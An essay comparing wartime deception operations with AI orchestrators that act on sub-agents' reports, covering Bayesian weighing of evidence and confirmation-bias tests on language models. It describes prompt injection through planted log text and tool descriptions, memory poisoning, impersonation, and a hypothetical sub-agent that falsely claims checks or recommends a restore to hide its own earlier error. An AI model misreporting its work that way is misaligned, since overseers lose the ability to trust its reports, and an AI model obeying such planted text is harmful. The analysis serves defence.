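# What wartime deception teaches about AI systems that act on other agents' reports

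## Deception operations, AI pipelines and the problem they share

Military deception means misleading an opponent so that he acts against his own interests. It works largely through reports, because a commander rarely sees the enemy's preparations himself. He relies on spies, intercepted radio messages, reconnaissance aircraft and his own staff, and an enemy who can plant, forge or alter some of that information can influence what he does next. Some AI systems now depend on reports in a similar way. One model divides a task among other models and acts on their answers, often without looking at the evidence behind them.

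Military deception has the longer record. Britain and the United States began to declassify their Second World War deception files in the 1970s, and historians have since reconstructed many operations from both sides. Research on false reports among AI agents is only a few years old, and much of it describes possible failures rather than actual ones.

### What a deception operation is

*Multidisciplinary Perspectives on Military Deception* (Daniel, Herbig and colleagues, 1980), a study for the Central Intelligence Agency, defines deception as "the deliberate misrepresentation of reality done to gain a competitive advantage". It builds this definition from narrower ideas, starting with cover, which means keeping a secret. Lying adds a falsehood that draws attention away from the secret, often with staged surroundings that make the falsehood look true. Deception also includes the audience's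 reaction, so a lie that nobody believes is not deception.

On this account, a deception operation has three aims, each depending on the one before: to shape what the target believes, to influence what the target does, and to benefit from it. Soon after taking charge of deception in the Middle East in December 1940, the British officer Dudley Clarke found that achieving the first aim does not guarantee the second. He persuaded the Italian command that the British would attack Somaliland, hoping it would send troops there. The Italians believed him, but they withdrew forces into Eritrea, the real British objective. Clarke afterwards taught other deception officers to decide first what the enemy should do, and then what the enemy would have to think in order to do it.

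American doctrine now plans deception around what the enemy will do. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Publication 3-13.4* has planners ask whether the target will see a staged event, whether he will accept it as valid, and what he will then do or refrain from doing. In the U.S. Army's *Army Support to Military Deception* (2019), a sample objective is to make the enemy keep his armoured reserve out of reach of the main attack for the first 36 hours. The manual makes one exception, for deception in support of operations security. This tries only to obscure what a foreign intelligence service can learn, and it needs no particular enemy decision to succeed.

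A deception operation involves a planner, a target and the channels that connect them. Planners in the Second World War worked in small special staffs, such as the London Controlling Section, and borrowed regular troops to generate false radio traffic or simulate encampments. The target is the person with the authority to take the action the planner wants. An enemy intelligence service is normally a channel to that person. Daniel and Herbig divide the people in that channel into monitors who collect information, analysts who evaluate it and gatekeepers who decide what goes forward. The U.S. Army uses the term "filter" for any point along the way that aggregates, synthesises or biases information.

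*Piercing the Veil of Darkness?* (Regens and Vandepeer, 2023) describes how a defender's intelligence both carries a deception to the commander and is a critical means of detecting it. Its example is Operation Mincemeat of 1943, in which the British put false papers on a corpse dressed as a Royal Marines officer. The German high command received the papers through its own intelligence service and failed to identify Sicily as the Allied landing site.

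A deception can aim to confuse its target or to make him certain of one falsehood. The first kind, ambiguity-increasing deception, multiplies the possibilities so that the target delays or spreads his forces thinly. Plan Bodyguard, which protected the Normandy landings of 1944, included threats to Scandinavia, several parts of France, Italy and the eastern Mediterranean. These threats helped keep German troops in Norway and the Balkans. Germany used the second kind, misleading deception, before it invaded the Soviet Union in June 1941. The historian Barton Whaley, whom Daniel and colleagues quote, described the result as a Stalin "quite certain, very decisive, and wrong". German planners had explained the build-up on the border as an exercise connected with an invasion of Britain, and Stalin also expected an ultimatum before any attack.

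Most real cases fall between the two. Fortitude South, the part of Bodyguard that pointed to a larger landing at the Pas-de-Calais, held powerful German forces there for six weeks after D-Day. Yet the Germans kept troops along the coast from Belgium to Cherbourg, and Daniel and Herbig place the operation about three-quarters of the way towards pure misdirection. They also note that a misleading deception tends to become ambiguous when the target delays his decision. The difference matters to anyone checking reports, because a target who has one neat explanation may see no reason to look further, whereas too many plausible explanations would alert him to a problem.

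### How an orchestrator uses sub-agents

*A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026) uses "AI agent" to mean a system built on a language model that takes in information, keeps track of its progress over several steps, makes plans, and acts through software tools or messages to other agents. In a common arrangement, one agent, the orchestrator, divides a task among sub-agents. Each sub-agent sends back an intermediate report, a finding that a later stage acts on.

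Suppose an online shop's server starts failing during the night and the orchestrator has to get it running again. It sends one sub-agent to read the server's logs, another to review recent software changes, a third to test the network and a fourth to inspect the database. The database sub-agent reports that records are corrupt and that the database must be restored from backup.

A restore overwrites the current data with an older copy, so every order since the last backup is lost. If the report is true, waiting prolongs the failure and may let the damage spread. If it is false, the orchestrator destroys good data to fix a fault that lies elsewhere. The sub-agent may have read thousands of lines of logs, but the orchestrator sees only a few sentences about them. It delegated the work to avoid reading the logs itself, so it cannot simply check the report against them.

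### Five ways the report can be false

The sub-agent may have made an honest error, such as mistaking a slow disk for a damaged one or inspecting the wrong database. *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems* (Nguyen, Ndebugre and Arremsetty, 2026) describes a case that involves no attack. One agent extracts the wrong user number from a conversation, and the next agent, assuming the number is valid, looks up the wrong customer's account. The error becomes harder to see at each step because the later agent does its own work correctly.

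False source material can also mislead a competent sub-agent. The log may be out of date or left over from a rehearsal of the same emergency, or an intruder may have written false entries into it. German readers of the Mincemeat papers could read every word accurately and still be wrong about Sicily. An army can also mislead its own staff by accident. The Joint Chiefs of Staff warn commanders to isolate the by-products of their deceptions in case their own staff take them for fact.

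With prompt injection, the planted text is an instruction. An error message in the log might contain a sentence telling any AI that reads it to recommend a restore. Unlike a false log entry, which misleads the sub-agent about the server, an injected instruction changes the sub-agent's job. The text doesn't have to be in the material under investigation. Chu describes outside programs that supply tools to an agent and hide instructions in the tools' descriptions.

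In impersonation, another program sends a message under the database sub-agent's name, and the orchestrator credits that trusted sub-agent with a finding it never made. The wartime counterpart is radio playback, in which captors use a seized radio set or its operator to send false messages to the operator's own headquarters.

Finally, the agent itself may misreport. It may claim to have run an integrity check when it did not, or recommend a restore because that would erase the traces of its own earlier mistake. An attacker who controls the sub-agent can produce the same result. In that case, the closest human parallel is the double agent, a spy who appears to work for one side while the other controls what he reports.

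In a spoofed report, someone or something has falsified the content or the apparent sender, whether or not the agent that passes the report on knows it. The term doesn't cover honest errors or logs that are merely old.

All five kinds of falsehood can reach the orchestrator as the same sentence, and a check that catches one may do nothing about another. Verifying the sender's identity, for example, exposes an impersonator but not an honest error. Chu makes the point more generally in a survey that divides agent systems into seven layers and offers a theorem that a control at one layer cannot detect an attack confined to another. How often each kind of falsehood occurs is much less clear. Nguyen and colleagues list 193 threats to multi-agent systems, but a generative AI model drafted the candidates and a single specialist did the initial review, so the list is a guide to what is possible but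 is little help in estimating how often each threat occurs.

### The chain from event to decision

In both deception operations and AI pipelines, a decision comes at the end of a chain. An event leaves traces in a source, a channel carries the information, a person or AI agent summarizes it, and someone acts on the summary. The table compares Fortitude South with the failing server.

| Stage | Fortitude South, 1944 | The failing server |
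|---|---|---|
| Event | The Allies prepare to land in Normandy | The server stops answering customers |
| Source | Simulated troop concentrations and planted stories | Logs, monitoring data and database files |
| Channel | Spies, reconnaissance and radio interception | The database sub-agent and its message link |
| Summary | Assessments that the main attack will come at Calais | "Restore the database from backup" |
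| Decision | Hold strong forces near Calais | Overwrite the current data, or wait |

A falsehood can enter at any stage after the event, and a true report can fail at the same stages. Daniel and Herbig list what can happen to a deceiver's signal. It may arrive with its intended meaning, be garbled on the way, arrive intact but mislead in a way the deceiver didn't plan, be dismissed, or never arrive. They drew up the list to show how hard deception is, although they conclude that deceptions usually succeed. The same things can happen to a true signal.

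Adding a human at the end of the chain does not necessarily shorten it. Nguyen and colleagues point to approval screens where a phrase such as "Update customer record" stands for a direct change to a live database. A technician who approves the restore from such a screen has read a summary of a summary.

### How much one report should change a belief

Bayes' rule, the standard result in probability theory for revising a belief in the light of evidence, gives a way to keep the report and the prior situation apart. In its odds form it reads:

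odds after the report = odds before the report × likelihood ratio

The odds before the report come from the base rate, which is how common the claimed event or condition is, leaving aside any evidence about this case. The likelihood ratio is the probability of receiving this report if the claim is true, divided by the probability of receiving it if the claim is false.

Suppose that one in ten failures of this kind needs a restore, so the odds that a restore is needed are 1 to 9. Suppose the database sub-agent recommends a restore in 80% of the cases that need one and in 20% of the cases that do not. The likelihood ratio is 80 divided by 20, or 4, so a recommendation to restore raises the odds to 4 to 9. The probability that a restore is needed is then 4/(4 + 9), or about 31%.

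Out of 1,000 failures, 100 need a restore, and the sub-agent recommends one in 80 of them. It also recommends a restore in 180 of the 900 failures that don't need one. Of the 260 recommendations, 80 are right, or about 31%. A recommendation multiplies the odds that a restore is needed by four, but the restore is still probably not needed because so few failures require one. Whether 31% is enough to act on depends on how much harm each kind of mistake would do.

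The 20% rate of false recommendations covers all five ways a report can be false. If an attacker finds a route into the logs and that rate doubles to 40%, the likelihood ratio falls to 2, the odds to 2 to 9, and the probability to about 18%, though the report may read exactly as before. A skilled deceiver tries to arrange the situation so that the false report is as likely as the true one would be. If he succeeds, the ratio is 1 and the report carries no information.

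These numbers have to come from outside the rule. An engineer can estimate them for honest error by running the sub-agent on past failures whose causes are known. An opponent who chooses when to strike has no such stable error rate, so any figure for him is partly a guess about his intentions.

### Where the comparison is weak

A wartime deceiver is a single opponent who directs his channels centrally, keeps them to one story, and adjusts as he watches the target respond. An intelligence officer can therefore ask what the enemy would want him to believe. That question doesn't help when a sub-agent has misread a disk error, so lessons from wartime deception apply most directly to AI cases where someone is attacking.

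AI agents also permit checks that no wartime headquarters had. An operator can rerun a sub-agent from the same starting point, give a copy of it a clean set of logs, or record every file it opens and every command it issues. A wartime staff could question a returning spy but could not rerun his mission under identical conditions. However, a second run on the same poisoned log may reproduce the same error, and a record is of little use if the suspected agent can alter it.

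Other differences favour the attacker. Four sub-agents may be copies of one model with the same blind spots, so a text that misleads one is likely to mislead the others. Mincemeat needed a body, a uniform and forged papers for a single attempt against a single enemy. An attacker can write a line of hidden text with almost no effort, place it on many pages and wait for any agent to read one. Chu also describes poisoned documents that enter an agent's long-term memory and affect an unrelated task weeks later.

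Prompt injection has only a loose military parallel. The nearest thing is a forged order, but armies can give orders and intelligence separate routes and separate marks of authority. A language model receives its instructions and the material it is examining as the same kind of text, and has to tell them apart by reading. Another gap in the comparison is that much of the theory of deception, including Regens and Vandepeer's account, rests on people's tendency to favour information that fits what they already believe. Experiments would have to establish whether language models share that tendency.

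## Why reports that fit expectations are believed

Under Bayes' rule, an expected claim needs less evidence to be believed than a surprising one. An opponent who knows his target's expectations can exploit this by sending a report that matches those expectations. The target then accepts the report on evidence he would have considered too weak for a surprising claim.

### Magruder's principle and the counts behind it

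It is generally easier to get an opponent to keep a belief than to change it, which American deception planners call Magruder's principle. It is one of ten maxims that date from the late 1970s, when the CIA's Office of Research and Development hired consultants to study deception. The US Army made the maxims doctrine in *FM 90-2*, its manual on battlefield deception. The manual's main illustration of the principle is the Pas de Calais, where the Allies knew from decoded German messages that Hitler already expected the 1944 landing.

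Whaley's *Stratagem* (1969) collected more than a hundred cases of surprise and deception in war since 1914. Heuer's psychological study, *Strategic Deception and Counterdeception* (1981), gives the results for 68 of them. Deception succeeded in 91% of the cases where it was tried, and 79% of the cases exploited the victim's preconceptions. No attacker kept his secret perfectly, and some more or less specific warning was available every time, but the surprise or deception still worked.

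Those two percentages don't show that matching a preconception helps, because they don't compare deceptions that did so with deceptions that didn't. *Deception Maxims*, a CIA-sponsored study dated April 1980, makes that comparison using a database of 232 engagements. Surprise followed 106 of the 110 deceptions that planners had matched to the enemy's preconceptions (96%) and 17 of the 21 others (81%). The difference is in the direction Magruder's principle predicts, but it rests on eight failures, four in each group. If two more of the 21 had succeeded, their rate would have been 90%.

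All these success rates are probably too high. Neither collection is a random sample, and Whaley recalls in the 2007 reprint that about halfway through his research he began looking closely for deception whenever a source reported surprise. This helps uncover hidden deceptions, but it is a poor way to estimate how often they work. Suppose attackers try 100 deceptions and half succeed. If a historian finds 45 of the 50 successes, because each surprised an army, but only 5 of the 50 failures, the calculated success rate will be 90%.

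A list of engagements leaves out deceptions that led to no battle. In Operation Cockade, in 1943, the Allies pretended to prepare landings on the Continent to keep Germany from moving troops to the Russian front. They planned 14 small raids to suggest that they were surveying the beaches, and launched eight. The Germans apparently noticed none of them. The US Army calls Cockade probably the largest deception failure on record. It says the deception failed mainly because an invasion that year was implausible, since German intelligence had more sources on Allied strength than the Allies could control.

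Cockade therefore supports Magruder's principle, even though its absence from the 1980 figures inflates the success rate. The true advantage of matching expectations is larger than in those figures if most of the missing failures went against expectations, as Cockade did, and smaller if many of them matched expectations.

Successes are also hard to count when a deception encourages the target to do what he was going to do anyway. German troops stayed in Norway in 1944, and the Allied planners concluded from decoded messages that their fictitious threat to Norway was working. According to the US Army, however, Hitler kept the troops there because he regarded Norway as his "zone of destiny". This weakens the case for the credit that Daniel and Herbig give the Norwegian part of Plan Bodyguard.

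### What the Germans checked in Operation Mincemeat

By the spring of 1943 Sicily was an obvious next target for the Allied armies in North Africa. Plan Barclay, the wider deception for the invasion, threatened other places in the Mediterranean and, as Daniel and colleagues describe, faked two postponements of the false landings. The planners had considered more threats, including some against northern and western France, but dropped them partly because the Germans might notice that Sicily was almost the only place nobody seemed to be threatening.

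Mincemeat supplied documents to support Barclay. The dead officer carried a personal letter from General Nye, in London, to General Alexander, in North Africa. It mentioned a coming attack on Greece and another operation in the western Mediterranean, for which Sicily would be the cover target. A second letter, from Lord Mountbatten, contained a joke about sardines that pointed to Sardinia. A German reader who believed the letters would have reason to dismiss real preparations against Sicily as part of the cover plan.

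A British submarine released the body off Huelva, in southern Spain, on 30 April. The National WWII Museum's *Secret Agents, Secret Armies* explains that the plan relied on officially neutral Spain to pass copies of the papers to Germany. British officials then made frantic efforts to recover the briefcase. Andrews, writing for History.com, notes that they counted on these efforts to persuade the Germans that the documents were real.

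Spanish officers took the letters out of their envelopes, let German intelligence copy them and returned them to the British. The first full German assessment, dated 11 May, went to the high command's operations staff. Baron von Roenne, the army's chief analyst of the western Allies, signed it, according to a passage from Ben Macintyre's 2010 history of the operation reproduced in Far Outliers' *Nazi Intelligence Failure in 1943?* (2026). He considered how the letters had been found, their form and their contents, and accepted them as genuine. The German naval staff noted a slight possibility that the British had planted them, and wanted to know whether the British realised that Germany had read them.

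No German doctor examined the body. A Spanish doctor had attributed the death to drowning, and the Spanish had buried the man before the Germans got their copies. He had died in London about three months earlier after taking poison, and a skilled pathologist might have found signs of this. The checks the Germans did make could hardly separate a real courier from a planted one, because each observation was about as likely in either case (in Bayes' rule, a likelihood ratio close to 1). The British could use the names of real officers, proper seals and a plausible tone in a deception, and they would have tried to recover a real briefcase too.

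The letters also fit Hitler's long-standing fear of a landing in the Balkans, a source of oil and metals for Germany. Mussolini expected the attack in Sicily. In mid-May, according to Admiral Dönitz's record of a conference, Hitler disagreed and said the captured papers confirmed the assumption that the Allies would strike mainly at Sardinia and the Peloponnese. The Allies invaded Sicily on 10 July with 160,000 troops.

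It is uncertain how much of this Mincemeat caused, since Barclay was pushing the Germans toward the same conclusion and Hitler was already leaning toward it. Macintyre also raises the possibility that von Roenne, an opponent of Hitler, never believed the letters and endorsed them anyway. If so, we can't learn anything about preconceptions from his assessment, and Hitler's remark to Dönitz is much better evidence for Magruder's principle.

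### Why contrary evidence has so little effect

Heuer attributes such cases to how people take in information. The more ambiguous a situation is, the more their expectations shape what they see in it, and an impression is hard to change once formed. He cites an experiment by Bruner and Potter in which people who first saw a blurred picture had trouble recognising it even after it became clearer. Intelligence analysts are in a similar position because they start work when the evidence is least clear, so a newcomer who sees only the later evidence may read it more accurately.

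Receiving reports one at a time makes this worse. An analyst who gets one item a day compares it with yesterday's, finds it too weak to change his mind, and files it. Twenty such items might change his mind if he read them together. American analysts said they had worked this way before the 1973 Arab-Israeli War, producing reports "assembly line fashion" from each day's material. Decision-makers also want an interpretation within two or three days of an event, and once an analyst has put one in writing, he and his organisation have an interest in maintaining it.

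A related effect, called anchoring, occurs when people estimate numbers. They start from an initial figure and adjust it as they learn more, but usually not by enough. In one experiment Heuer reports, experimenters showed participants evidence of their own bias and urged them to correct it, but the participants remained biased on the next set of questions.

People also tend to trust a few consistent reports more than a larger set containing some contradictions, even though a few reports can easily agree by chance, just as a coin can land heads two or three times in a row. A deceiver therefore needs to send only a few reports, provided that nothing credible contradicts them. Collecting more information doesn't reliably correct this. In the experiments Heuer reviews, it generally made people considerably more confident without changing their accuracy, because they interpreted the new items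 through the view they already held.

General suspicion can backfire for the same reason. An analyst who looks for deception will probably see it in whatever does not fit his expectations, which may be the true evidence. Whaley's cases of captured war plans are consistent with this, since defenders rejected most of the genuine plans.

If a target has no expectation that an attacker can exploit, the attacker can create one. Early in 1942 the Germans jammed British radar at the same time every day, and the operators came to blame the atmosphere. On 12 February three German warships escaped from Brest while the operators dismissed the jamming as more atmospheric interference. The British also created an expectation, by sending fast Mosquito bombers to Berlin along one route for some time. In August 1943, on the night of the main raid on Peenemünde, eight Mosquitoes on that route drew 203 German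 fighters to Berlin.

Heuer warns against generalising too freely from laboratory work, and admits that it is hard to prove a particular bias caused a particular military mistake. He also resists concluding that preconceptions should simply count for less. Abraham Ben-Zvi studied five surprise attacks, including Pearl Harbor, and found that in each one the defenders discounted specific signs of attack because of settled assumptions. But Ben-Zvi did not look at the times when defenders had discounted alarming signs and been right, and an assumption that lasts for years may last because it is usually correct.

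### Experiments with language models

*Failing to Falsify* (Jhaveri, GX-Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested one part of this problem in language models, the choice of evidence, by adapting an experiment that the psychologist Peter Wason published in 1960. Wason told 29 people that 2-4-6 obeyed a hidden rule and asked them to find it by proposing other sets of three numbers. The rule was any three increasing numbers. Someone who suspects "even numbers rising by two" and tries 8-10-12 will learn that it fits the rule, but not whether the guess is too narrow. Trying 1-2-3 would expose the mistake, because it fits the rule but not the guess.

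Only six people got the rule right at their first announcement. They had proposed an average of 1.79 sets that contradicted their current guess for every one that agreed with it, compared with 0.24 for the others.

Jhaveri and colleagues ran 80 such games on each of eleven models, counting a model with and without its reasoning mode as two. Each game began with three numbers that satisfied four different rules, one of which was the hidden rule. In each of up to 45 rounds, the model guessed the rule, proposed a new set of numbers and was told whether the set satisfied the hidden rule. Every model proposed more sets that fit its guess than sets that contradicted it, and the ratio of contradicting to fitting sets ranged from 0.14 to 0.72. Success rates ranged from 6% for the smallest model without reasoning to 73% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

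The researchers then tried two instructions that psychologists had developed for people. "Think-in-Opposites" is an instruction to take a property of the model's last set and build a new set with the opposite property. "Dual-Goal" is an instruction to look for two rules at once, one for the sets that fit and one for those that do not. The headline result is that average success rose from 42% to 56%, figures that match the averages for the six reasoning models in the paper's results. For the five models without reasoning, Think-in-Opposites raised the average from 19% to 25%, and Dual-Goal lowered it to 13%.

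Training can provide some of the same benefit. Jhaveri and colleagues trained a small model on its own answers to the Think-in-Opposites prompt. It then did better without the prompt, and it also improved at finding out which objects switch on a machine. On a set of hard mathematics problems, with several retries allowed, its score rose from 33% to 60%. A larger model's score rose from 73% to 80%, a difference that could be due to chance.

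But confirmation bias does not fully explain failure. Three Qwen3 models found more rules with their reasoning mode turned on, even though they used a smaller share of their tests to challenge their guesses.

*FALSIFYBENCH* (Bertolazzi, Tentori and Bernardi, 2026) replaced the numbers with categories. A model might see three vertebrates and have to discover that the hidden category is "animal". Across 12 models, each playing 100 games, those that relied more on tests that agreed with their current guess succeeded less often (a rank correlation of −0.779). The best model, GPT-5.2-Chat, solved 75% of its games, and 27% of its tests agreed with its current guess, compared with 66% to 82% for the models without extended reasoning. A preference for confirmation is therefore not a fixed property of language models. Both teams tested models older than the strongest ones now in use.

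Both games favour contradicting tests by design, because the player's first guess is usually too narrow. The psychologists Klayman and Ha showed in 1987 that the right test depends on how the guess relates to the truth. Suppose an orchestrator suspects that one disk is damaging records when the whole storage system is at fault. Checking more records on that disk will keep confirming the guess, and only checking another disk can correct it. If the orchestrator instead suspects the whole system when only one disk is bad, it can refute the guess by checking records it expects to be damaged and finding them sound.

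### Which human causes carry over

These games measure the kind of choice an orchestrator makes when it decides which sub-agent to send where. If it suspects the database and asks only for signs of database trouble, it may miss an earlier network failure. Jhaveri and colleagues distinguish this choice from the task of reading a report that has already arrived. Neither team's games show whether a model accepts a false report more readily because it fits the model's expectations. They also don't test for anchoring or for misplaced confidence in a few consistent reports. An orchestrator that sees only short summaries would be highly vulnerable to such overconfidence.

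Some of Heuer's causes, such as a reputation to protect or a long-held fear for the Balkans, have no direct equivalent in a model. But a pipeline can reproduce part of the effect if the first diagnosis stays in the text that the orchestrator rereads at every step.

An operator can remove that diagnosis from a model more easily than a human analyst can set it aside. Heuer suggested that analysts ignore their earlier judgements and think a problem through afresh, but he admitted that he knew of no evidence that people can do this. The operator can start a new copy of the model and give it all the reports together, without the earlier conclusion. The new copy will still have whatever expectations the original acquired in training. An attacker can study those expectations by testing reports on the same public model, much as the Allies learned Hitler's expectations from decoded messages.

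Giving an orchestrator a specific step to carry out is more promising than telling it to beware of confirmation bias. Heuer's participants stayed biased after a warning, while the two instructions that helped the reasoning models were procedures for choosing the next test. Both procedures came from studies in which they had helped people.

### Writing down the expected answer first

One such step is to record the expected answer, and what would refute it, before reading any reports. Heuer recommends listing the possible explanations and the signs each would produce, because people tend to ask only whether evidence supports the explanation they prefer, when it may support the others just as well.

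Suppose the orchestrator in the server example thinks that a software change at 2:10 a.m. caused the failure. It notes that errors should then begin after 2:10, and that an earlier error of the same kind would count against this explanation. It also lists two other possibilities. The database may be damaged, which sound records in the live files would count against, or the log may be old or false. The database sub-agent then reports errors from 1:30 and recommends a restore. The orchestrator could easily have dismissed the early errors as unrelated if it had not already noted that they would count against the software explanation. It still has to check the live files for sound records before it restores the database.

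For Mincemeat, a similar note might have read, "If this man was a courier who drowned, a post-mortem will be consistent with drowning." That would have directed attention to the body, whereas finding the letters credible gave nobody a reason to examine it.

The evidence for this practice is indirect, since it comes from Heuer's advice and experiments on choosing tests, neither of which involved an orchestrator reading sub-agents' reports. Writing a guess down could also make the orchestrator more likely to stick with it, so the note needs to include rival explanations and observations that would count against each. The orchestrator should keep the note out of the sub-agents' instructions, because a sub-agent that knows the expected answer may look only for that. It should also keep the note from attackers, who could use it to write a convincing false report.

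## Checking who sent a report

A reader who trusts the name on a report may look less closely at what it says. When the database sub-agent in the server example recommends a restore, the orchestrator has three separate questions to settle: whether the sub-agent sent the message (identity), whether it was doing its own job or following someone else's instructions (control), and whether the database is actually corrupt (truth).

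Who sent a report, whether someone else controls the sender, and whether the report is true are separate questions. A digital signature can prove that the message came from the database sub-agent, but it stays valid even if that sub-agent was obeying a line of text planted in the log. A sub-agent that nobody else controls can still misread the log. An enemy can also send true reports. In the winter of 1941–42, Hermann Giskes, who ran German military counter-espionage in the Netherlands, gave an informer information he could safely give away, so that the Dutch resistance would trust the man. *De kettingreactie in het Englandspiel* (Van Rietschoten, 2011) traces a chain of arrests that began with that informer.

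The chain became known as the Englandspiel, or "England game". Giskes used captured British radios to report on a fictitious resistance movement, and for more than a year Britain's Special Operations Executive (SOE), which organised sabotage in occupied Europe, sent agents to join it.

### The capture of Huub Lauwers

An SOE radio operator had a code and a security check. The code kept the enemy from reading his messages, and the check was supposed to show London that he was free. Huub Lauwers's check was a deliberate mistake in every sixteenth letter, or in a letter at some multiple of sixteen. According to TracesOfWar's *England game*, his instructors told him that if the Germans caught him, he could eventually transmit for them, provided he left out the check. Transmitting would help keep him alive, and London could use the radio link to send the Germans false information.

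SOE parachuted Lauwers into the Netherlands in November 1941 with a saboteur, Thijs Taconis. The informer, George Ridderhof, soon won the confidence of their contacts in the resistance. Giskes didn't believe Ridderhof's first report and told him to take it to the North Pole, a remark that gave the German operation its code name. On 6 March 1942 the Germans arrested Lauwers in The Hague with three unsent coded messages. They already understood the British coding system from earlier arrests, so he gave up his code and agreed to transmit. He told them that his security check was to write "step" or "stip" for "stop".

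According to TracesOfWar, Lauwers sent the three old messages on 12 or 15 March with the true check still in them. On 19 March he sent his first message under German direction and left the check out. Time's *Books*, a review of Giskes's memoir, says instead that he planned to omit the errors at the first session, on 15 March. If TracesOfWar is right, London received three correct checks from a prisoner, because he had put them in before his arrest. The checks showed that he was free when he coded the messages, but he had been captured by the time he sent them.

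### Why London explained the omission away

MI6, Britain's foreign intelligence service, received SOE's radio traffic until July 1942. It noticed the missing check and told SOE. Major Charles Blizard, the head of SOE's Dutch section, blamed the omission on poor equipment, nerves, forgetfulness or atmospheric interference. He postponed the arrival of the next agent but let a supply drop go ahead. Lauwers took the postponement as a sign that London had understood. Then, on the night of 27 March, SOE dropped the agent Nol Baatsen to a reception party that included Ridderhof, who knew the password.

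According to van Rietschoten, SOE also reasoned that the Germans could not have supplied the intelligence Lauwers was sending, and it pointed to an earlier weapons drop that had succeeded. It took the apparent truth of the reports as evidence that the sender was free. But Giskes had good reason to make the reports look true, and Ridderhof had been present at the weapons drop.

Some of London's difficulties were real. Agents' transmitters were weak, many messages arrived garbled, and a check of one wrong letter was easy to lose. SOE considered the checks unreliable and judged messages mainly by their content. Its staff looked into each missing check separately and kept no tally. Decoders sometimes skipped the letter groups containing the check.

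The Spectator (1953) argued that the story implied either treachery or nearly inconceivable incompetence, because a trained operator can recognise a colleague's touch on the Morse key as surely as a familiar voice. But SOE did not record its operators' touch until 1943, and according to TracesOfWar, stress and interference distorted it and a skilled operator could imitate it. Lauwers worked the key himself until October 1942, so his touch would have confirmed his identity without revealing that he was a prisoner. After that, the check might have exposed the German operators who replaced him.

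Lauwers said after the war that he had tried other warnings, including the word "caught", broken up and hidden in the routine signals of a transmission. The British later burned the telegrams, so no record confirms this. But in 1945 a later head of the Dutch section acknowledged that messages had arrived without their security checks.

### How much a missing check should count

Suppose that the check is missing from one in five messages sent by free operators and from nine in ten sent under enemy control. An omission is then 4.5 times as likely under enemy control (0.9 divided by 0.2). If the enemy holds one operator in twenty, one omission raises the probability of control from 5% to about 19%, so an innocent explanation is still more likely.

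An office that assesses each omission separately will get 19% every time. If the omissions are independent, three of them together have a ratio of 4.5 × 4.5 × 4.5, or about 91, which raises the probability of control to about 83%.

Omissions often share a cause, though. An operator who never understood the check will leave it out every time. Suppose this is true of one free operator in ten, and the other nine leave it out of one message in nine. The overall rate among free operators is still one in five, but the chance that a free operator omits it three times running is about 10%, compared with 0.8% if omissions were independent. The ratio for three omissions falls from 91 to about 7, and the probability of control falls to about 27%. If every operator, free or captured, either always includes the check or never does, the ratio stays at 4.5 however many omissions London counts.

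An operator's history can make some of these shared causes less likely. Lauwers had sent 17 messages before his arrest, all with the correct check, so he understood it. Laplace's rule of succession, a standard estimate for small samples, puts such an operator's omission rate at 1 in 19. At that rate, a single omission has a ratio of about 17 and raises the probability of control to 47%. All the other rates here are invented, but the 17 messages were available to Blizard, and they made forgetfulness and a faulty set less likely explanations. A new fault or poor reception that night was still possible.

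### Replies that gave the check away

In May 1942 the Germans arrested another SOE operator, Han Jordaan, and sent a message in his name without his security check. London replied with an order to instruct an operator in using security checks, and reminded Jordaan not to forget his own. Jordaan, with little choice left, then gave his check to Giskes. *Spy fiasco cost Britain 50 agents* (Lashmar and Staerck, 1998) quotes a similar reply from newly released British files: "You ought to use your security checks." The Germans already knew that checks existed, but they learned from London that the one they needed was missing.

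SOE's French section repeated the mistake in the summer of 1943, after the Germans captured Gilbert Norman, a radio operator for the Prosper network in Paris. By the usual account, the Germans sent London a message on his radio without his second, true check, which he had kept from them. The section scolded him for forgetting it, which revealed to the Germans that the check existed.

At the rates used above, free operators include the check in 80% of their messages and captured ones in 10%, so finding it cuts the odds that the operator has been captured by a factor of eight. Once the captors can include it as often as free operators do, it no longer helps tell the two apart. An orchestrator that tells a suspect sub-agent which check its message failed likewise helps an attacker pass that check.

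Leo Marks, who was responsible for agents' codes at SOE, found a sign of enemy control that did not depend on a secret mark. Agents coded by hand, often in a hurry and in danger, and they made so many mistakes in some messages that London could not decode them. In his memoir *Between Silk and Cyanide* (1998), Marks recalled becoming suspicious because the Dutch traffic had too few of these mistakes. If one genuine message in ten is unreadable, the chance of receiving 50 readable ones in a row is about 0.5%, whereas someone coding safely at a desk might easily produce 50. A deceiver who learned of the test could add mistakes. Marks published his account more than fifty years later, and nobody could check it by counting the errors because the telegrams had been burned.

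### How MI6 handled the same warning

MI6 gave its operators the same instruction about capture. The Germans captured one of them, Willem van der Reyden, early in 1942. He gave up his code and transmitted for them, but left out his security check. Van Rietschoten, who works from Loe de Jong's official history of the Netherlands in the war, writes that MI6 broke off contact immediately.

German evidence supports part of this. The CIA research note *North Pole Documents* (1964) compares papers that a German intelligence major gave to the British in 1945 with the memoirs of Giskes and of Joseph Schreieder, the security police officer who worked with him. Giskes claimed only to have heard of van der Reyden's arrest. Schreieder wrote that Giskes had helped persuade van der Reyden to call London and was present the next day when the Germans tried and failed to get an answer. The major's papers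 support Schreieder's account, because they list van der Reyden among the prisoners and mention a promised pardon.

A poor radio link could also explain why London didn't answer the call. But MI6 also broke contact in October 1942, when the Germans used the radio of another captured agent, Peter Niermeyer, to send a message without the check. According to TracesOfWar, MI6 saw through other attempts as well. Bad reception is unlikely to explain repeated refusals, though MI6's archives are closed and its reasoning is not available.

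MI6's rule was stricter than SOE's, but a service that breaks contact after a single omitted check will soon lose many free operators if they omit it from one message in five. MI6's checks could also leak. Schreieder wrote that van der Reyden revealed the code and check of a colleague, Aart Alblas, whom the Germans then monitored and arrested.

### How the Englandspiel ended

From May 1942 SOE announced its agents' arrivals over the captured radios and arranged for people to meet them. Dutch policemen working for the Germans greeted the parachutists, chatted with them about their missions and then handcuffed them. Interrogators told each man that London had betrayed him, and recited details of his training to prove it. Many were shocked into talking, which gave the interrogators more details to use on the next prisoner. The new arrivals also brought radios and codes. By the end of October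 1942 Giskes had 12 channels, and he drafted the telegrams himself.

Lashmar and Staerck report that someone raised serious doubts as early as July 1942 and that the section head ignored them. SOE's own inquiry criticised a "failure when suspicion had once been aroused to test suspicions".

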